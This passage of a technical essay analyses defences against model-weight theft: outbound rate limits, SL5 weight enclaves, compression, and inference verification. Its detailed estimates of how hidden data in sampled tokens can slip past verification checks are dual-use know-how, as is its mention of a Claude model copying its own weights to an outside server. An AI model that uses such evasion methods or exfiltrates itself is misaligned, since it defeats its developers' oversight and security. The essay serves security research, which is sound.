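Neither document gives a figure for the limits or for how long a theft would take. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the limits first among ten notable controls on weight security but gives no figure either, so outsiders cannot tell whether a theft would take hours or years. The report mentions "multi-terabyte model weights", so the one-terabyte example is, if anything, small.

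Anthropic's security standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers. It does not cover states that target the company with new methods, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

An outbound limit has to cover every place that holds a copy of the weights. Customers can use Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 report requires these cloud partners to have equivalent security and lists nine controls, including audit logs and penetration tests. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include outbound limits.

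The February report also considers a scenario in which a Claude model copies its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic rated its security for the weights as only a weak mitigating factor in that case. It relied more on monitoring the model's work and on evidence that the model had no hidden goals that would lead it to try this. Anthropic issued another risk report in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

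### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 draft around the attackers that Anthropic excludes. They also assumed a different use of the models. Their main example is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose models are more valuable for that research than for serving customers.

The draft describes an outer network, called the SL5 network, that contains smaller networks called weight enclaves. The SL5 network handles development, training and internal use. It can span several sites but has no connection to any outside network. The enclaves contain only the systems that need the weights to train a model, run it or study its internal workings. When a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs outside the enclaves, in a confined part of the SL5 network.

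Four rules govern the enclaves:

- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.
- Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, under guard.
- Only tested and signed software may run inside, so nobody can write and try out code there.

The hardware cap is meant to work even if nobody detects the theft, while Anthropic's limits are meant to give its security staff time to react. A hardware cap also needs a much smaller trusted computing base than most of the defences in earlier cases. An owner who relies on seL4 has to trust thousands of lines of code and a complicated processor, but a rate limiter only has to count data or slow it down. The limiter still has to be placed where no cable bypasses it.

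The one-building rule follows from the cap, because machines that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, and a link fast enough for that could also be used to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

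The draft sets no number for the cap. It tells owners to choose a cap that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the attackers they expect, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The Orange Book did give figures, although Gligor found little to justify them.

Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, for contributing. They note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents, so the acknowledgments are not evidence that either company plans to build weight enclaves.

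### Whether the draft requires a covert channel analysis

The draft adapts controls from NIST's catalogue, but its section on protecting systems and communications omits the one for covert channel analysis, SC-31. The section instead calls for monitoring traffic patterns and looking for hidden data. A later version may add SC-31, because the first covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues intend to add controls from existing high-security standards.

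A cap on outbound data does not limit the information carried by its timing, but timing adds very little to a leak as large as the weights themselves. Suppose an enclave sends packets of 12,000 bits under a limit of a million bits per second, which allows about 83 packets a second. If a Trojan horse could control the timing of each packet to within a microsecond, and a receiver could measure it as precisely, the timing would carry roughly 14 extra bits per packet, or 1,100 bits per second.

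A covert channel carrying about 1,000 bits per second would need more than 200 years to leak a terabyte on its own, but it could leak a 256-bit key in a quarter of a second. Inspecting packet contents would not stop it. An owner who keeps valuable keys in the enclave therefore still has reason to do covert channel analysis.

### How much text has to leave

Thiergart and colleagues state that the draft's cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They write that the owner needs other controls where this is not true.

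A large public service may send out so much text that a limit on its outbound traffic would not stop someone from quickly copying out the model's weights. Rinberg (2026), in *text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. Both figures are rough guesses from outside the company. If they are right, OpenAI would need a limit of about 93 million bits per second to serve its customers, and a whole model could leave at that rate in a day.

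The estimate of daily text starts from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg allows 2 bytes per token, counts half the tokens as output and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. A trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes in the post, so these assumptions give 4 terabytes of output a day. A reader who started from Google's traffic and the reported size of the Grok models put both the daily text from one data centre and the weights at 1 to 10 terabytes. On either estimate, a day's output is about as large as a model.

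The one-day figure assumes the worst case, in which the thief uses all the permitted traffic. Another reader objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. A thief who took only a tenth of the permitted traffic would need ten days. But because demand varies, the owner has to set the limit above the average, and a thief can use the spare capacity without interrupting service.

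Limits at different sites also add up, much as Gligor warned about channels used in parallel. If ten sites hold the same model, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a tenth of the time. The SL5 draft allows enclaves at several sites, so an owner with copies at more than one would have to divide the permitted traffic among them.

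### Compressing the weights

A thief can compress the weights before sending them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reported that an attacker could shrink them by a factor of 16 to 100, compared with up to 4 for methods designed to keep a model running efficiently. Thieves can compress weights further than a company serving customers can because they can accept a copy that takes a great deal of computing to restore.

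Those factors apply to weights of 16 bits each. If the terabyte model has one-byte weights, its owner has already halved it, so the same compression would shrink it by a further factor of 8 to 50. The thief would then need to take 125 gigabytes at the lower factor or 20 gigabytes at the higher one:

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | 125 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 250,000 years | 32,000 years | 5,000 years |
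| 100 bits/s | 2,500 years | 320 years | 51 years |
| 1 million bits/s | 93 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 billion bits/s | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

The evidence is better for the lower factor than for the higher one, but neither factor comes from a test on a model of this size. Brown and colleagues achieved the factor of 16 on a model with 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. On a model with 7 billion weights, the score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at a factor of about 10, although they had put much less work into restoring that model.

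By one estimate, a model with 70 billion weights may be compressible by a factor of 160. The estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a full test of what the model could still do. Larger models seemed easier to compress, so a cautious owner should not assume that the low end of the range is the limit.

Brown and colleagues also calculated what compression would do to a theft from a public service. They supposed that the owner inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the weights in answers to accounts that the thief controls. The time needed is:

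days to steal the model = compressed size ÷ (daily traffic per account × number of accounts × share of traffic that can hide data)

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 3.6 terabytes, which the thief compresses by a factor of 32. At most, the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of their traffic. With those maximum values, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Data per account | Full weights | Compressed weights |
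|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same and half an hour of speech | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and half an hour of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assumed a 0.1 percent chance each day that the owner detects the theft. Under this assumption, the chance of completing a theft through text alone rises from about 0.2 percent without compression to 83 percent with it. These estimates probably overstate the thief's chance of success, because the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief sends, a limitation they acknowledge.

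The kind of output affects traffic even more than compression does. Speech requires a thousand times as much traffic as text. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce speech or images, so that only the language model's output is subject to the tightest limit.

They also tested three other defences. One trained the model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. Another regularly rewrote the weights in an equivalent form, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief could easily undo this for one layer, though recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

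They favoured the third defence, a hidden mark that records where and when someone made a copy. It required few resources and survived further training, but they did not test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it. Such a mark helps trace stolen weights but does not slow the theft.

### Compressing the answers

The owner can use compression too. Smaller answers would let the owner lower the limit without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this compression could go. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

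The lossless method puts a copy of the same small language model on each side of the boundary. The model predicts each next word of the answer, and the sender transmits only enough to confirm or correct the prediction, so likely words take very few bits. With a general-purpose small model, answers from a large collection of real conversations shrank to 18 percent of their original size. Adapting the model to the topic of each conversation reduced that to 9 percent.

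If the customer does not need the exact words, the large model can first rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On mathematics and programming problems, this reduced the size to about 3 percent of the original.

Their most extreme method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only the ten answers have to cross the boundary, because the large model can run a copy of the small one to generate the same questions. The answers take ten bits, which is between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of the size of a full response.

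The next table applies these results to a service that sends a terabyte of text a day. It assumes that the owner sets the limit at exactly the compressed traffic and that the thief can use all of it:

| How the owner sends answers | Data per day | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 3 hours |
| Exact compression | 90 gigabytes | 11 days | 1.4 days |
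| Brief rewrite | 30 gigabytes | 33 days | 4 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.6 to 4 gigabytes | 8 months to 4.6 years | 1 to 7 months |

If the owner uses exact compression on the text and the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes about a day and a half, compared with a day if neither side compresses anything. If the thief can instead shrink the weights to 20 gigabytes, the theft takes only about five hours, even with exact compression of the text.

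The last row is much further from practical use than the others. On problems that the small model had failed and a stronger one had solved, the questions led to a correct answer in 7 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the test. The small model did about as well on several of the easier tests when it answered its own questions, so some of that improvement did not come from the large model. Rinberg and colleagues also gave the large model the correct solution, which it would not have in real use.

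When the questions fail, the system has to send longer answers, which soon make up most of the traffic. If half the answers needed a brief rewrite instead, the average size would be at least 1.5 percent of the original, which is only about twice as good as rewriting everything.

Even exact compression can fail in practice, because the small models on the two sides must make identical predictions, and slight numerical differences between machines can make the rest of an answer unreadable. A thief can also use the same methods, for example to get more of a company's private text out within a given limit.

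Rinberg and colleagues suggest arranging models in layers, with the most capable ones under the strictest limits and a weaker model outside writing the full answers. The SL5 draft similarly describes a powerful model in the enclave that sends out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models carry out. The draft also recommends removing a model's working notes from its answers, combining results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Rinberg and colleagues point out that layers add little if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, since all of them would need the strictest limit.

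### How low the limit has to be

These figures quantify the draft's assumption. To protect the terabyte model for a year, an enclave could send out at most 2.7 gigabytes a day if the thief could not compress the weights, 340 megabytes if the thief could compress them to 125 gigabytes, and 55 megabytes if to 20 gigabytes. A public service that sends a terabyte a day far exceeds all three limits, even with exact compression.

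Limits on outbound traffic are more likely to work at a company that uses its best model only for its own research. Rinberg surveyed about 20 people in AI safety on their use of models and estimated a small team's traffic at about 0.7 gigabytes a day. Lossless compression would reduce that to around 64 megabytes a day. At that rate, a thief would need more than five years to take 125 gigabytes, or ten months to take 20. With a hundred such teams, the times fall to about 20 days and 3 days. The limits can therefore fail inside a company as well, particularly if many automated researchers share one enclave.

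The owner also has to decide how many days the limit should delay the theft of a full copy. A limit that only has to give security staff a week to notice and respond can be 52 times higher than one that has to last a year. For a 20-gigabyte copy, the one-week limit is about 2.9 gigabytes a day. Anthropic's approach depends on staff responding in time. Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that holds even if nobody responds, so it has to delay the theft until the weights are no longer worth stealing.

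### Small secrets in the same building

An outbound limit protects small amounts of data much less than it protects model weights. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research and software among the assets that need protection, because they could help a rival build a comparable model. A ten-page description of a new training method is about 240,000 bits, which would take a quarter of a second to send at a million bits per second and only 40 minutes at 100 bits per second. The draft has to rely on other measures to protect research, such as isolating the outer network and vetting the people who use it.

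Some weights are small. A company may adapt a public model to its own work by training a private adapter, a compact set of changes to the model. Rinberg puts the size of an adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 0.7 gigabytes a day, the ordinary traffic of a small team, an attacker could send one out in 20 minutes to 7 hours.

Encryption keys are the most dangerous case, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy of a model needs only the key to read the weights. A Trojan horse in the enclave then has to send just 256 bits through the limit, rather than a terabyte. That takes about four minutes at 1 bit per second, the rate that the Orange Book called acceptable in most environments, and about 11 days at one bit per hour.

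The SL5 draft makes this case more likely, since it requires large transfers to travel on encrypted media. If the media carry weights, each transfer takes a complete encrypted copy outside the enclave. Someone who copies a drive in transit can keep the copy until the key leaks, so the guards have to prevent copying as well as theft.

Thiergart and colleagues propose separate protection for keys. They want the AI chips to store keys in a dedicated part of the hardware that the host machine cannot read, and they recommend emphasising keys when deciding which operations need two people's approval. They also suggest splitting secrets so that no one person holds all of one. If the hardware uses a key internally and never releases it, a Trojan horse cannot obtain it to send out. The owner can also use a new key for each transfer and destroy it after delivery, so that a thief has only a short time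 to steal it.

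## Checking a model's answers for hidden data

A limit on outbound data has to leave room for a service's answers, and a thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the model's weights in that text. The answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, because the service has to produce them. The owner cannot close this channel but can check whether the model would have written what the server sent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes such a check and calculates how much data could still get past it. One of the five researchers works at Anthropic.

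### How ordinary text can carry hidden data

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today is", for example, the probabilities might be 1/2 for "sunny", 1/4 for "warm" and 1/8 each for "mild" and "cloudy", all of which would read naturally.

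A thief who controls the server can choose each token instead of letting the sampler draw it. In the simplest code, one likely token, such as "sunny", stands for 0 and another, such as "warm", stands for 1, so each token carries one bit. An accomplice posing as a customer can read the bits if they know the model's token probabilities. They might get these from a smaller model that the thief stole earlier, or from one trained to imitate the service's answers.

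A better code takes the probabilities into account. Suppose "sunny" stands for 0, "warm" for 10, "mild" for 110 and "cloudy" for 111. If the thief encrypts the stolen data first, its bits look random, so "sunny" comes up half the time and "warm" a quarter of the time, exactly as in honest text. The average number of bits per token is the entropy of the draw:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

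Entropy measures how unpredictable the draw of each token is. Claude Shannon proved that no code can reliably carry more bits than the entropy of the text the thief sends. The thief could raise the entropy to 16 or 17 bits per token by using every token in the vocabulary equally often, but a simple filter would catch the resulting gibberish.

Data hidden in natural-looking text is much harder to detect. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, if standard cryptography is secure, a thief can hide almost as much data as the text's unpredictability allows, and no practical test of the text will detect it. The model's owner therefore needs information about each answer besides its wording.

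### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A sampler's draws only look random. The computer calculates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. The model, the prompt and the seed together therefore determine almost every token of an honest answer. The check uses this as follows:

1. A gateway between the servers and the outside world records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
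2. The owner picks some of these records at random.
3. A trusted machine, isolated from the servers, runs the same model on each prompt and its recorded answer to get the probabilities at every position.
4. The machine repeats each draw with the recorded seed and compares the result with the token that the server sent.
5. It flags tokens that the seed would not have produced, and security staff investigate.

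In step 3, the machine always continues from the recorded answer, even after a mismatch. If it continued from its own choice, one different token would change the rest of the text and make every later token look wrong. Working from a finished answer also lets the machine process all the positions at once, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating the answer one token at a time.

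The owner can check a small share of the traffic. If one answer in a hundred contains hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of about 12,500 has the same chance of including at least 100. The owner may need the larger sample because a single altered answer may not look suspicious enough to raise an alarm.

### Why honest answers do not always match

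Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it worked from left to right, because each 0.4 would disappear in rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. Two machines running the same model can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities even when neither is being used to hide data.

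Tiny rounding differences between chips rarely change which token a model picks. A common sampling method gives each token a score based on its probability, adds a random number that depends on the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. If "sunny" beats "warm" by 2.3 to 1.1, a rounding difference has no effect. If the totals are 2.310 and 2.309, another chip might put "warm" first. The trusted machine has to accept either token in a near-tie, so a thief can send one bit by choosing between them.

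Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when one machine checked another's output. Where the tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The share of matching tokens also depends on the service. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, and the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points in the text. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, the answers branched at only 0.2 percent of points.

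The owner may be able to remove this freedom. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that Nvidia's chips gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in each batch were the same. The only exceptions were certain programs for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The server would have to record one extra number, the batch size, each time it ran the model. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, though the largest complete test used a model with only 4 billion weights.

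A thief who controls the server could presumably still choose the batch size that produces the most convenient token. The alternative is software that gives the same result for every batch size. An early version reduced the number of tokens a server could produce by about 20 percent, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown with its own.

### How much can still leak

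Rinberg and colleagues did not try to guess which code a thief would use. They counted how many tokens the check would accept at each position and assumed that the thief could use all of them:

most bits at one position = log2(number of acceptable tokens)

If only one token is acceptable at a position, the thief can send nothing there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and four allow two. Adding up the bits across all positions gives a limit for the whole answer, whatever code the thief uses.

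The experiments used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, and 500 prompts from real conversations. The check first scored how likely it was that rounding differences alone had produced each token. On the largest model, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so the check also included a second test. This test classed a token with a poor score as suspicious if it was among the model's most likely choices, and as dangerous if it was not. With a cut-off of eight choices, a suspicious token could carry at most three bits.

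With both tests, the most that could leak from the largest model was less than 0.5 percent of what its tokens could carry in theory. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of more than 200 times, so a one-day theft would take over 200 days. The check wrongly flagged about 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous.

That comparison starts from the rate for gibberish, about 16 bits per token, and 0.5 percent of that is 0.08 bits. The table also includes the simple code that chooses between two plausible tokens. The table is based on a service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at two bytes per token, all of which the thief can use. The smaller sizes are those of the compressed copies from the discussion of outbound limits.

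| What the thief sends | Bits per token | 1 terabyte | 125 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token in the vocabulary | 16 | 1 day | 3 hours | 29 minutes |
| One of two plausible tokens | 1 | 16 days | 2 days | 8 hours |
| Only tokens that pass the check | 0.08 | 200 days | 25 days | 4 days |

Compared with the simple code, the check slows the thief by a factor of about 12, not 200. But 0.08 bits is an upper limit that assumes the accomplice knows both the seed and the exact probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much slower. Kezins (2026) found in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that an attacker could cut the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

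The owner can lower the limit by keeping the seed secret from the accomplice and restricting how many alternative answers the server can try. If 2 percent of positions then have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token, and leaking a terabyte would take more than two years. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this calculation is simplified, since a thief may find prompts that produce more near-ties.

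A larger service leaks more data per second at the same leakage per token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that verification would still leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For a site with 200,000 AI chips, it estimates a worst case of about 40 million bits per second, enough to leak a terabyte in under three days. Such a site would produce about 70 times as much text as the table assumes. An outbound limit is therefore still needed alongside verification.

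### Masking and what the owner must trust

The check is a practical form of masking, Lampson's rule that the caller must determine everything a confined program puts into a channel. The prompt, the model and the seed determine the answer, so the server can't choose what enters the channel, except when candidate tokens are nearly tied. Recomputing the answers enforces the rule.

The trusted machine usually checks an answer after it has left, so the check is closer to an audit than to the work of Lampson's supervisor. It has an advantage over the audits of Secure Xenix because the trusted machine can work out what an honest server would have sent, while Secure Xenix's logs could not show whether a user was sending a bit or saving a document. The owner could also hold back each answer until it passed and generate a new one if it failed, but this would require checking every answer, not just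 a sample, and customers would wait longer.

The limit on the leak holds only under several conditions:

- **The trusted machine is honest.** A thief who has broken into the servers must not be able to break into this machine as well. It also holds the weights, so it needs an outbound limit of its own, which can be very tight because it only has to send out its verdicts.
- **The log is accurate.** If a thief can record an honest answer while sending a different one, the check is useless.
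- **The sample is unpredictable.** A thief who knew which answers the owner would check could hide data in the others.
- **The server cannot choose the seed.** Otherwise a thief could try many seeds and send the answer that happened to carry the right bits. Every token would pass.
- **Nothing else leaves.** Every outgoing message must answer a recorded request, and the thief must have no other channel, such as the timing of the messages.

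Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to help with the last condition. It sends packets at times the server does not control and rewrites header fields that could hold hidden data. A separate machine can then check the text. The gateway is meant for international agreements on AI, under which one country would verify what another's data centre was doing. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the operator must show that an approved calculation predicts the data centre's output. A more accurate prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of a secret project.

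The trusted machine also has to copy the server's sampling method exactly. Many services save time by having a small model suggest tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any suggestion that is likely enough, even if the large model would have drawn a different token. The check then has to accept more tokens, so more data can leak.

Even a perfect check would not catch a model that itself hides data in its answers, for example because an attacker trained it to. The trusted machine would run the same weights and produce the same text.

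### Testing without a fixed end

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, an owner who checks a million tokens that carry no hidden data will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A patient thief can also avoid sending any token that looks dangerous. The owner therefore has to combine weak evidence from many answers, and Rinberg and colleagues left each service to work out how.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) described a test that an owner can run indefinitely with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Mismatches caused by rounding mostly happen when the top two totals are nearly tied. In the paper's experiments, between 10 and 40 percent of tokens mismatched when the top two totals were closest, and fewer than 0.1 percent when they were furthest apart. The test therefore looks for answers with mismatches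 where the gap is wide, because rounding rarely causes those.

The owner first collects answers from a server known to be honest and uses them to set an upper limit, *q*, on how often an honest answer contains such a mismatch. The test then works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the server is dishonest. After each answer, it multiplies the money by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a wide-gap mismatch and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the gambler's money by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If 10 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit from an honest server.

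A gambler in this position has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning one dollar into 200, however long the game lasts, so the test raises the alarm when the winnings bring the balance to 200 dollars. The owner may also have set *q* too low, which has a chance of up to 0.5 percent and brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1 percent. In practice, the test bets separately on seven gap widths and averages the results, so the owner doesn't have to guess which width a thief will use.

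Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. When the thief did not know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the test caught every stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It never raised an alarm on the honest streams. They also ran the earlier check, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, and it missed all of these attacks and raised false alarms on every honest stream.

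A thief who knows the seed can find the near-ties and hide data only there. The next table shows the share of these streams that the new test caught within 250 answers, at three leak rates for each model:

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
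| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The test did badly on the last two models because their honest answers contained more wide-gap mismatches, which made the thief's mismatches harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. A small rounding difference can change which parts the model uses, and this may magnify the difference's effect on the answer, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. Watching for longer would help only if the leak pushed mismatches above the limit for honest answers.

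The 1 percent guarantee depends on conditions staying the same. If customers start sending different kinds of prompts, or the owner changes the software, the owner may have to measure *q* again on a server that is known to be honest. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also processed one request at a time. A busy service, with batches of changing size, would probably produce more mismatches even without a thief, and a thief could hide data among them.

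The attacks they tested also required the service to show customers the probabilities of its most likely tokens, and several large companies do not show these. Withholding the probabilities blocks these codes, but a thief could use a slower code that needs only the text.

At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day would leak about 1.9 gigabytes a day. A thief would need almost a year and a half to take a one-terabyte model, or 11 days to take a 20-gigabyte copy. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length Qwen3-30B-A3B gave in these tests.
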